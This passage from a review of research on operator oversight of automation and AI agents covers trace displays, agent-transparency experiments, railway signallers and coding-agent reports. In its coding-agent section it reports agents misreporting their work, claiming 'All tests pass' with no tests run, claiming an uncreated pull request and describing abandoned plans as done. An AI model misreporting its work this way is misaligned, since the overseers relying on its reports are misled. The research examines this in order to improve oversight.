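The one faulty pizza order shows that a trace can also be wrong. The trace listed three items as added to the cart by the agent, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. Unlike a pure action log, this kind of trace mixes recorded steps with the agent's own account of them. The participant would have had to check the cart to find the error, because even reading every line of the trace would not have revealed it.

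The second study tried three shorter presentations of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a "specification", which was a checklist of what a correct answer required, followed by the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could still open the full trace. The table shows counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Presentation | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
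|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Summary with links | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The specification led to the most accurate judgements but took over two minutes longer. But each presentation came with its own three tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants' explanations are better evidence of what went wrong. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can make a sensible plan easy to see without making it as easy to notice that the agent misread a price while following it.

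On average, participants preferred the specification most overall and the full trace least. But those who also ranked the designs for checking an answer put the full trace first, because of its detail.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification and the full trace in one interface. When users selected a requirement or an assumption, the interface took them to the relevant step and highlighted the evidence in the text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes to judge each one.

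| Measure | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when people rightly accepted an answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected when using the original trace. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the changes in speed, overall accuracy and overall confidence all include zero. The interval for the rise in confidence when people missed an error only just excludes zero.

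The confidence ratings are the most worrying result. With the original trace, people who accepted an answer were on average 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. With the new interface that gap disappeared, so lower confidence was no longer a sign of a possible mistake. The new interface may have made people's trust less well calibrated while making the work feel easier.

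One likely reason is that the researchers wrote the checklist by hand, following the agent's own reasoning. If the agent wrongly treated a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick beside it. The links took people to evidence the agent had chosen, but the error might be on a page it had never opened. Several participants said they would still want a search engine to check whether anything was missing.

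The setting may also have hidden some benefit. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which could have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. In everyday use they might put in less effort, and a guide to the trace might then help more. On the other hand, they knew they were supposed to look for errors, and half of the answers contained one. People who use a more reliable agent would have less reason to look for errors.

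Other researchers are building tools that link an agent's claims to evidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results show why tests of such tools should measure speed, accuracy and users' impressions separately. A 14-person study of *HANSEL* (2026), which offers interactive evidence for checking a web agent's answers, measures all three separately. It compares the tool with an ordinary chat interface that gives the final answer and links to its sources. People see the agent's steps in both conditions. Tests should also record how confident people are when they are wrong, since a tool could speed up checking and please its users while making them more confident in their mistakes.

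### Matching the record to the question

The experiments differ in what they asked people to find out, which explains much of the disagreement between them.

| Operator's question | What helped | What did not | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed while I was away? | A sortable table of significant changes, linked to the map | Replay at high speed | The table saved 13 seconds per change when finding changes was the only task |
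| What should I do about it? | Possibly a timeline of events that affect the mission | A table of every change, in a busy task | No significant difference in two timeline studies, and about half a second's delay with the table |
| Did the agent get the right answer? | Possibly a checklist of requirements and assumptions | A flowchart of the agent's steps | Over two minutes more with the checklist alone, and 12 seconds less with the checklist linked to the trace |

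The first question is the easiest to answer with a record, because a designer can define in advance which changes count and software can detect them. Judging whether an agent's answer is right is harder. The answer may depend on a price the agent misread or a source it never consulted, and no simple rule would pick out the relevant step, so people may not find the error even when a complete log contains it.

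Software can detect changes like the Royal Majesty's switch to dead reckoning. The ship's officers could see only the current state, like the people in the replay experiment who had only a map and missed about four in ten changes. The CHEX results suggest that a dated line in a short table would have made the officers more likely to notice the switch. But CHEX's users knew that changes were coming and that they had to report them, while the officers thought nothing had changed.

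## Experiments on whether more information overloads operators

If extra information overloads people, their decisions should get worse or slower as a display shows them more about a system. Researchers test this by building several versions of a display, each adding information to the last. Many of these experiments add the SAT model's three levels one at a time, and sometimes then add uncertainty.

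Most of these experiments vary what people see about the present, not the past, so they bear on history displays only indirectly. They test the effect of a fuller display, but not of a record that grows for months while most of its contents stop mattering. Two projects tested something closer to a history display. One told people how old a system's information was and the other showed operators what an automated agent had already done, but neither addition helped.

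### A robot that carried supplies

The Autonomous Squad Member is a simulated robot that carries supplies for a group of soldiers and chooses its own actions. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) had 45 students follow it on a screen and answer questions about what it was doing. One group saw only its current status. Another also saw the areas that would help or hinder it, which explained its choices. The third saw all this plus its predicted status and the uncertainty. The researchers expected both situation awareness and workload to rise with each addition, but neither differed significantly between the groups. With about 15 people in each group, only a large difference was likely to reach significance.

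A later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues had a better chance of finding a difference, because each participant used every version of the display. Participants also had to watch the surroundings for threats, which should have made overload more likely. According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, there were four versions:

- the robot's current state, surroundings, resources and goal
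- the same, plus the main reason for its actions, such as saving time
- the same, plus the predicted effect on its resources and arrival time
- the same, plus marks around some icons to show uncertain information

People understood the robot's reasoning better with the third version than with the second, even though both showed the reason for its actions. The predictions in the third version may have made the reasons more concrete. For example, a detour meant to save time is easier to understand if the display also shows the expected arrival time. People were also better at predicting the robot's future state with the third version than with the first two, and they trusted the robot more. The uncertainty marks in the fourth version brought no further benefit. Workload was about the same across the versions.

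These results count against the simple prediction that more information overloads operators, at least for a display of small icons that the designers had tested with users. But participants only monitored the robot and never had to accept or reject its decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether their higher trust would have led them to accept a wrong one.

### RoboLeader and the age of its information

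In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) ran two experiments with RoboLeader, a software agent that helps one person manage a convoy of vehicles. Each experiment had 60 participants in three groups. Participants guided three vehicles through a simulated city in three missions of about half an hour each, and had to decide whether to follow RoboLeader's advice. They also watched camera feeds for hostile targets, read messages from a commander and answered the commander's questions.

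RoboLeader suggested a change of route six times in each mission, and two of the suggestions were wrong. To recognise the wrong ones, participants had to use what the commander had told them about activity in the area. One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw the reason for it, such as dense fog ahead. The last group saw the suggestion, the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, for example one or four hours.

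| Average per person | Suggestion only | With the reason | With the reason and its age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected, out of 12 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Trust score, from 12 to 84 | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Showing people the reason for RoboLeader's suggestions cut the number of wrong suggestions they accepted by almost two-thirds. Also showing the reason's age undid most of that improvement. The differences in wrong acceptances were statistically significant, but those in wrong rejections were not. People who saw the reason alone made the best decisions about wrong suggestions and had the lowest average trust in RoboLeader.

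Wright and colleagues say the extra detail began to overwhelm people, but they also say it created ambiguity. Ambiguity seems the better explanation. The age of a report takes only a couple of words, which people can read in about half a second. Participants also had time to think, because the simulation paused from when they acknowledged a suggestion until they accepted or rejected it. They may not have known how to use the information. For example, a four-hour-old report of fog doesn't show whether the fog is still there.

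This matters for history displays because the age of information is a small item of process history. The experiment suggests that a timestamp alone can do harm if people cannot tell what it implies. A message such as "fog report is four hours old and may be out of date" might work better, though Wright and colleagues did not test such wording.

The second experiment gave people much more information. The map showed events on both the current route and the suggested one, and RoboLeader's explanations covered every event and the weight it gave each. On average, people accepted 1.00 wrong suggestions when given no explanation, 0.90 when given the reasons, and 1.50 when given the reasons and their age. None of these differences was significant.

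People with no explanation had accepted 3.25 wrong suggestions in the first experiment, so information about the other route seems to have helped more than any explanation of RoboLeader's reasoning. This compares different groups of people in separate experiments, but the gap is large. It suggests that an operator who can check advice directly needs an explanation less, much as Price argued about confidence figures.

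Participants using the fuller map took about 11 to 12.5 seconds on average to reject a wrong suggestion, compared with 7.5 to 8 seconds in the first experiment. Those with less working memory, the capacity to hold and use information for a short time, accepted more wrong suggestions. The overload account would predict this, but differences in working memory explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in mistakes.

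### Faster with more information, or slower

In a study by Mercado and colleagues (2016), students defended a simulated military base with unmanned vehicles, choosing between plans that an agent proposed. They saw the basic plans alone, the plans with the agent's reasoning, or the plans with its reasoning, predictions and uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that students with the fullest display were best both at accepting good recommendations and at rejecting bad ones. They took no longer and reported no more workload.

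Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different interface and separated uncertainty from the other predictions. Performance was again best with the fullest display, and workload again did not rise, but this time people took significantly longer to respond. The layout may be the reason. Mercado and colleagues had conveyed information through text, a pie chart and the appearance of vehicles on the map. Stowers and colleagues moved most of it to a separate area below the map, so people had to look back and forth. The two studies also compared different versions of the display, which could explain the slower responses instead.

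In a study by Helldin and colleagues (2014), people used an automated classifier to identify targets. Those who saw how accurate its sensors were and how uncertain its results were classified more targets correctly and trusted the classifier more, but they also decided more slowly and had a higher workload.

The type of information may partly explain why the results conflict. Mercado's agent had already predicted the outcomes of its plans, which spared operators that work, as Chen and colleagues expected computers to do. Showing operators a sensor's accuracy gives them more to think about, because they still have to decide whether it is a reason to doubt a particular classification.

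The best example of a fuller display saving effort is in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023). The 193 participants chose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from an aid called the Recommender. The right choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Hazards on the map, such as thunderstorms, changed these values.

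One display showed the Recommender's final score for each vehicle on each measure. A fuller one also showed which hazards the score included and how much each had added or subtracted. Participants with the fuller display made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average, compared with 18.0 seconds for the others, and rated their workload lower, at 53.0 out of 100 compared with 57.6. If the Recommender had left out a storm, participants with the fuller display could see that its symbol was missing from the graph, while the others would have had to reconstruct the calculation.

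Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their display saved time because it used icons and graphs, while others had mostly used text. This may explain part of the difference, but Mercado's participants also read text and were not slowed down. Slower decisions are not always a sign of overload. Helldin's participants took longer but made fewer mistakes, a tradeoff that may suit an analyst who has an hour but not a pilot who has ten seconds.

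A more important weakness of the fuller Recommender display was that it helped people accept right advice but not reject wrong advice. When the aid was reliable in 90 per cent of trials, people rejected 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations with the fuller display and 67 per cent with the simpler one.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, which pooled six of their laboratory's experiments on similar tasks. Overall, a fuller display led to faster correct decisions, lower workload and less disuse, meaning that people rejected correct advice less often. It did not reduce misuse, the acceptance of wrong advice, and it made people more inclined to agree with the aid.

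### Seeing how a model works and missing its mistakes

The best-known evidence for overload comes from research on apartment pricing rather than vehicle control. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) report a series of experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. Some people saw how much each feature, such as floor area or number of bathrooms, added to the model's estimate. Others saw only the estimate. Both groups used functionally the same model.

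People who saw how a simple model with few features worked were better at predicting its output. But people who saw how a model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, such as a badly wrong price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers tentatively attribute this to information overload, in which a person following the model's arithmetic has less attention left to notice the odd combination of rooms.

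The experiments did not find that people followed the model more closely in general when they could see inside it. This is evidence against another explanation, that seeing inside the model made it more persuasive. Overload therefore looks like a more plausible explanation here than for RoboLeader, where the harmful addition was tiny.

The finding also shows that the relevance of information depends on the decision. The model's workings were accurate and clearly explained, and they helped people predict its output, but they were a poor guide to whether a given apartment was the kind of case the model handled badly. Similarly, an operator shown the workings of the icing aid might learn exactly how it weighs temperature and still overlook that the aircraft has entered severe ice.

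### What the reviews found

Reviews of experiments on transparency have generally found more benefit than harm, but the early evidence was thin. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, Bhaskara (2017) found only five studies that compared levels of transparency, including some of those on RoboLeader and the Squad Member. Information about an agent's reasoning usually improved performance, but the fullest display was not always the best. Information about uncertainty had inconsistent effects, raising usability ratings in Mercado's study and lowering them in Stowers's. Bhaskara concluded that too much information might overwhelm operators, although response times and workload ratings had mostly stayed the same across levels of transparency.

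Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) searched more widely in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They screened 1,575 papers and found 17 that met their criteria, all experiments on safety-critical tasks.

| Outcome | What the experiments found as transparency increased |
|---|---|
| Workload | Rose in 2 of the 17 studies, and otherwise stayed the same or fell where results were available |
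| Situation awareness | Improved or stayed the same in the 9 studies that measured it |
| Accepting right proposals and rejecting wrong ones | Improved in 3 studies of people who judged an agent's proposals, and did not change in 1 |
| Time to respond to proposals | Shorter in 2 studies, longer in 1 and unchanged in 1 |

The benefits were clearest when people had to judge an agent's proposals, or supervise it and step in when necessary. They were less clear when people only watched, perhaps partly because there was little to measure when nobody had to intervene.

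The counts are encouraging, but a study of 10 people counts as much as one of 176. The results could not be combined statistically because many papers reported too little detail. Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the task, such as students. The review also excluded technical reports, which is how the US Army Research Laboratory published its full RoboLeader results and the first Squad Member experiment, though shorter papers from the same projects could still qualify.

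One of the two increases in workload was also small, and oddly it was in physical workload. People who supervised a robot on a track rated this workload higher when the robot explained itself more fully. The researchers thought participants might have counted the extra reading as physical effort.

### A history display in a nuclear control room

Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed nuclear plant operators. The experiments are the most direct test in these reviews of showing operators a system's history. In the first two, operators received more information about the automation that controlled individual components, some of it beside those components on the existing displays and some of it spoken. The operators found the task less complex, detected more problems, responded to them faster and completed more of their goals.

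In the third experiment, a more independent agent started up the whole plant while the operators monitored it. Some of the operators had two extra displays, which showed the agent's current step, any alerts, its upcoming actions, and its past and current activities. The display of past activities is close to the history of process in the broader version of Lee's proposal.

The extra displays did not improve situation awareness or help operators achieve their goals. Operators with these displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often, but they did not report a higher workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant.

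The displays also contained current and future steps, so the history may not have been the harmful part. The third experiment also differed from the others in the type of agent as well as the layout. Even so, the result should worry anyone who plans to put an agent's activity log on its own screen. The participants were trained operators doing a realistic version of their job, and the display left them less aware of faults in the plant the agent was supposed to be running.

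History does not always have this effect. In two studies from the same review, people who supervised unmanned aircraft received more information about what the aircraft could do, including a picture of an aircraft's past, present or predicted flight path. Their situation awareness improved and their workload fell. A line showing a past route takes up little space and helps people see where the aircraft is going. But the aircraft also sent messages explaining what the operator could control, so the benefit may not have come from the path alone.

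### Why workload ratings can miss overload

The control-room result shows why unchanged workload ratings are weak evidence that a display is harmless. Most researchers measure workload with a questionnaire such as the NASA Task Load Index, which asks people how mentally demanding, rushed, effortful and frustrating a task was. Someone who ignores half the display has less to do, so they may give the same rating as someone who never had that half.

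People can also save effort by agreeing with the system. In the pooled analysis by Tatasciore and colleagues, the fuller display lowered workload and made people more inclined to accept the aid's advice. Workload probably fell partly because the display did some of the arithmetic, but it may also have fallen because people checked less. Workload ratings do not show how much each contributed. However, people did not catch more wrong advice, which suggests that they did not use all the time they saved to look for errors.

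The first RoboLeader experiment also suggests that lower reported workload can be misleading. People who saw the age of the information reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw only the reason, though these differences did not meet the stricter threshold Wright and colleagues had set for individual scales. They also answered more questions about their surroundings correctly, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions. Wright and colleagues think these participants may have neglected the route decisions and attended to something else, which would make the mission look easier on a questionnaire.

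The timing of the ratings makes short periods of overload hard to detect. In the RoboLeader experiments, people completed the questionnaire once, after three missions that lasted about an hour and a half in total. If the display had overwhelmed them for ten seconds at each of the 18 suggestions, they would have been overloaded for three minutes, or about 3 per cent of the time, and might have forgotten it by the time they answered.

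Small samples add to the problem. Wright and colleagues calculated that 60 participants would give them a good chance of detecting medium to large effects, so the study could easily have missed a modest increase in workload. A finding of "no significant difference" in a study of this size does not rule out a harmful effect large enough to matter in a cockpit.

Other measures can reveal effort that people don't report. In one Squad Member experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues review, people's eyes rested longer on the display as it showed more, which suggests they were processing more information. But such an increase is overload only if it harms something else.

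A better test would vary how long people have with each display, since overload should ease with more time. It would also include faults that appear only outside the added information, like the deviations in the nuclear plant. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fuller displays did not offset the harm from high time pressure or from other tasks, so the benefits found in calmer conditions may not carry over to an emergency.

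### Letting operators choose what to see

If a full display helps with some decisions and hinders others, designers could let operators open it when they want it. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with the Recommender in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. The Recommender was right in 80 per cent of trials. In one block of 50 missions, participants could choose between a simple display and one that showed how the Recommender had calculated its scores. In the other blocks, the researchers chose the display.

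When participants could choose whether to open the fuller display, they did so on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, although it appeared immediately and caused little clutter. Sixteen per cent of participants in the first experiment and 24 per cent in the second never opened it. In the first experiment, participants opened it more often on missions they expected to be difficult, but not on missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus.

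Being able to choose whether to open the fuller display did not improve accuracy compared with either fixed display. In the first experiment, workload ratings were also higher with the choice, perhaps because it added another decision. The fuller display had little overall effect on accuracy in these two experiments even when everyone had to use it, so there was little benefit that optional access could have kept.

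People asked for more information when a mission looked hard. A hidden fault can make a decision look easy, so operators may not ask for the record when they need it. This supports the earlier objection to showing the record only on request.

Tatasciore and colleagues suggest showing people how difficult each mission is likely to be for them, based on their performance on similar missions without the aid. This would be a small history of the operator's performance, which few displays include. It might help people recognise when they need more information, but it would not warn them about a fault in the aid.

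### Showing a cue when trust seems wrong

Another approach is for the system to interrupt only when it detects a problem. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested this in an online experiment where people used a simulated drone to look for potholes. At each checkpoint they could inspect a photograph of the road themselves or let the drone do it. The drone was right 90 per cent of the time in good weather and 50 per cent in a storm. The instructions gave people's average accuracy as 75 per cent. An indicator on the screen always showed the drone's current reliability.

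When the storm began, the weather changed visibly, thunder sounded and the indicator dropped. Among people who received no further warning, most kept using the drone, and the rate of manual inspection rose from 15 to 22 per cent, which was not a significant change.

Other groups received a cue if they kept relying on the drone when it was less accurate than they were. The cue was a warning sign, a falling tone, a cartoon drone, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea." With the verbal cue, manual inspection rose from 17 to 63 per cent. People also switched more often with the other cues, but only the verbal cue produced a significantly higher rate than no cue. The evidence for cues in general is therefore weaker than Taylor's summary of the study suggests.

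In the storm, people's own inspections were right about 86 per cent of the time, and the drone was right half the time. People who did 22 per cent of the inspections themselves and left the rest to the drone should therefore have been right about 58 per cent of the time overall, and those who did 63 per cent themselves should have been right about 73 per cent of the time. The observed figures were 60 and 72 per cent. The difference in accuracy between the groups was not statistically significant, although a related measure of how well people told potholes from clear road did improve significantly with the verbal cue.

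This experiment counts against the idea that a simple, visible performance figure is enough. The indicator was always on the screen and contained little information, so overload probably was not why people ignored it. Okamura and Yamada contrast their result with McGuirl and Sarter's, whose pilots used a continuous display of confidence. Okamura and Yamada suggest their participants may not have had time to learn what the indicator meant for the drone's results. The storm section covered only nine checkpoints in the main analysis, and people never learned the correct answers.

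The cue also depended on information that a real system may not have. The experimenters controlled the drone's accuracy and assumed correctly that people would do better in the storm. A real system would have to estimate both and detect when conditions had changed, which the Royal Majesty's autopilot failed to do when the GPS signal disappeared. A process history could serve as an input to the cue. Software could check it for changes of mode and warn the officer about them, so the officer wouldn't have to read every entry.

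The software also checked for reliance on the drone at more than one checkpoint and showed the cue only after the person had pressed the button, so the cue could improve later decisions but not the one that triggered it. This delay is acceptable when someone is inspecting potholes one after another, but a pilot deciding whether to enter a cloud may not get another attempt.

### Adjusting the display automatically

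A system could also adjust how much it shows to suit the operator. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* recommends something like this after the RoboLeader experiments, because the effect of an explanation seemed to depend on what people already knew and how inclined they were to trust automation without checking. Bhaskara describes a related proposal by Joseph Lyons, a researcher on trust in robots, in which a robot monitors whether its supervisor is overworked or tired and, if so, gives an alert or offers to take over more of the task.

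For a history display, this could mean showing only mode changes while the operator is busy and restoring the full record later. But operators are often busiest when they most need the record, so the display could hide an entry that matters. Operators would also need to know whether a shorter list meant that less had happened or that the software had hidden some entries. A count such as "12 routine entries hidden" would help, but it would give them one more thing to read.

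Progressive disclosure, which starts with a simple explanation and adds detail in stages, is a more predictable version of the same idea. Springer and Whittaker (2019), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied users of a program that assessed the emotional tone of their writing. People expected a version that gave feedback as they wrote to perform better than one that gave only an overall result, but they no longer thought so after using it. Some found the running feedback distracting, and it disrupted the simple rules they had formed about how the program worked.

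Springer and Whittaker's second study suggested that new users may benefit from simplified feedback that initially hides possible errors, so that they can form a workable idea of the system. That may suit a writing program, where a mistake does little harm. It is hard to reconcile with calibrated trust in an icing aid, because a pilot who first learns about the aid without being shown its possible errors would trust it too much and have to unlearn some of that trust later.

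## Operators at work: session records, interviews and surveys

Unlike most participants in the experiments, people at work may use the same system for years and have to answer for their mistakes. Studies of people at work can show what they look at, what they skip and what they say they want. None of the studies below compared operators with and without a history display, so they cannot show whether such a display would improve decisions.

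### Railway signallers and their automation

In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed British railway signallers who worked with Automated Route Setting (ARS), which uses the timetable to set a route for each train and decides which train goes first when some are late. ARS does not show in advance which route it will set. Signallers watch it and step in when they expect a poor decision, usually by setting a route before ARS does or by switching it off for one section of track.

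The 21 signallers worked at eight workstations in four signalling centres, and all had used ARS for at least five years. A researcher sat with each of them from 4:30 to 6:00 pm and recorded their activity every five seconds. On average they spent 48 per cent of the time monitoring, 9 per cent intervening, and 22 per cent on things unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea. Afterwards they rated 19 statements about ARS, including "I understand how ARS works" and "I trust ARS".

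Signallers at the same workstation faced almost the same traffic, so Balfe and colleagues could compare those who intervened a lot with those who intervened little. The eight who intervened least reported more trust in ARS than the five who intervened most, and a better understanding of how it worked and why it made its decisions. The two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly.

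Laboratory studies usually find that reliability and competence matter most to trust. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding may matter more in real safety-critical work. A simpler explanation is that all the signallers used the same dependable system, so its reliability could not explain differences in their trust.

The comparison involved only 13 people. With 19 statements, about one significant difference would be expected by chance, and Balfe and colleagues found seven, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. But they did not test what the signallers understood. The signallers who intervened least were also more inclined to agree that ARS "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although ARS does not show which route it will set. These signallers may have rated the system favourably on everything because they liked it.

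The researchers also did not record whether each intervention was necessary. They treated interventions as disuse, but stepping in would have been right if ARS was about to send a slow train ahead of an express. The study therefore cannot show which group had better-calibrated trust.

Its most useful finding for history displays may be that signallers agreed that ARS performed well in normal running but strongly disagreed that it did so during disruption. They had learned this from years of experience, without a display. A record sorted by conditions might teach it to a new signaller sooner. Of the three statements about understanding, the one about why ARS makes its decisions scored lowest. A short history of process, with entries such as "freight train held, express due in two minutes", might help with that, whereas a record of results would not.

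### What coding agents leave out of their reports

A signaller can see the trains on the screen, but someone who gives a task to an AI coding agent often sees only the agent's final message, which is its own report of what it did. This partly resembles what Lee proposed, because it is a simplified history of process, but the agent itself selects what to leave out.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much these messages contain. They used 5,851 sessions in which developers worked on their own projects, with 355,942 tool calls. A tool call is a single action by the agent, such as reading a file or running a command. The software around the agent logs each call automatically, so the researchers could compare the agent's account with a record the agent had not written.

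The researchers used two main measures of completeness. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. Recoverability is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. To measure recoverability, the researchers had a language model read the report and list the types of action it implied. They scored the list from 0 to 1, deducting for actions it missed and actions it wrongly added.

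Suppose an agent reads five files, makes three edits and runs the tests twice. It then reports, "I edited the date parser and ran the tests." The two claims match one edit and one test run, so the report omits eight of the ten actions, or 80 per cent. A careful reader would list one edit and one command. Both are correct, and the recoverability score is twice the number of correct items divided by the combined length of the list and the log:

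2 × 2 / (2 + 10) = 0.33

In the real sessions, reports referred to an average of 9.4 per cent of actions. The average recoverability score was 0.20. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log, which may overstate the amount recovered. In the example, the reader recovered a fifth of the actions and scored 0.33. In a session with a score of 0.20, a reader who listed no incorrect actions would have recovered only about 11 per cent of the actions. The score also doesn't reflect which file the agent edited or the order in which it worked.

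These figures are less serious than they seem, because a short report has to leave out most steps. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, so "I updated all twelve test files" would count as a reference to a single edit. A report with four accurate claims would therefore still omit 55 of the 59 actions, or 93 per cent. A report that listed every action would be as hard to read as the log.

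The omission rate counts all missing steps equally, although some matter more than others. In the example, it would be 80 per cent whether the unmentioned edits corrected a typing error or disabled a security check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich identified 1,148 commands in the logs, 0.3 per cent of all actions, that looked hard to reverse, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A developer would learn more from the share of those commands that reports mention than from the overall omission rate.

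Omission was also a poor warning sign, because its rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

### Claims with nothing behind them

A false claim is more dangerous than an omission because it gives the reader a reason not to check. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims against the logs by hand and found no supporting action for 63 of them. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files but running no tests. Another reported that it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge new code into a project, but its log contained only commands for inspecting existing work.

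The researchers took the sample from claims that simple rules had failed to match to the log, so it contained the harder cases. The 63 claims are therefore not evidence that agents invent two-thirds of what they report.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had asked a language model to judge such claims across the whole collection, but the hand check showed that its verdicts were unreliable. The model accepted 66 of the 99 claims, compared with 36 accepted by hand. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They therefore draw no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35 per cent of all claims lacked support. They argue that the omission figure still holds, because a judge that credits agents too readily would understate omission.

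*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 41 per cent said they often saw an agent report work as finished when parts of it were missing or broken.

A small history display could expose some of these claims. If the software showed "Test runs: 0" beside "All tests pass", the developer would not need to open the log to see that no tests had been run. The software would have to take that count from the log, not from the agent.

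### Reports that follow the plan

Agents usually write a plan before they start, and they often depart from it. In the 2,646 sessions with both a recoverable plan and a log, they skipped an average of 28 per cent of the planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich asked whether the final reports described what the agents did or what they had planned.

Their measure takes the share of the report's steps that match the plan, in order, and subtracts the share that match the log. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file but never runs the tests, then reports all three steps. The whole report matches the plan and two-thirds of it matches the log, which gives a score of 0.33.

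The median score was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work. But scores rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55), and in the sessions with the greatest departures, reports tended to be closer to the abandoned plan than to the work.

Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. The score can be positive only when the agent departs from its plan, because if the agent carries out every planned step in order, anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. The better evidence of drift comes from the sessions with the greatest departures, where the reports could have matched the log but were closer to the plan. Even in those sessions, the comparison sorts steps into only six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so a report that names the wrong file can still count as a match.

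The study covers only coding, and 83 per cent of its sessions came from one tool, Claude Code. The model that extracted the plans and claims belonged to the same family as most of the agents. These limits affect how far the exact figures apply to other agents, but the hand-checked examples still show that an agent can confidently report work that never took place.

### How developers check an agent's work

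Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. The developers put most of their effort into setting limits on the agent and working out a plan with it before it started, and reviewing the result afterwards. They rarely watched it work. Most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative, and when developers did look, they only glanced at it.

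They also relied on shortcuts when they reviewed the result:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was right.
- They spot-checked the code, the agent's reasoning and its summaries.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

The first shortcut, comparing the report with the plan, looks risky given the evidence of drift, because the two may agree even when neither describes what happened. The reliability of the second depends on where the developer gets the test results. Output from the tests themselves is evidence, but an agent's statement that they passed may not be.

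Some developers treated an unusually long run or conversation as a sign that the agent had lost track of the task. One said that after 30 minutes to an hour, the agent started doing things the developer had not asked for. Elapsed time is a simple kind of history that is quick to read. It can prompt a closer look, though it does not show what went wrong.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the group mostly gave agents small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers could manage without watching the agents because the tasks were small. People who leave an agent running for hours may not be able to, and the interviews contain little about how they cope.

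In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four software engineers using an agent called Cline to write a script that copied data between spreadsheets. The engineers paid close attention while Cline planned the work. When it started writing and running code, two of them looked away from the laptop. A third said of the output, "I'm not reading all of that".

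The engineers then answered questions without looking at the code again. None could say how many functions (named blocks of code) the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

Catalan and colleagues attribute the loss of attention to information overload, but they did not show that more information led to worse decisions. The agent produced the right spreadsheet, which the engineers could check by opening it. Not reading the code may have been a sensible way to save effort on a low-stakes task. It would be less sensible if the script also deleted the original files, because the engineers could not tell that from a correct spreadsheet. The study had only four participants, so it is useful mainly as a description of how attention can fade.

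### How often people read logs and approve actions unread

Many tools ask the user for permission before an agent runs a command or changes a file. These requests let the user stop a harmful action, and the answers provide some evidence of how closely people supervise.

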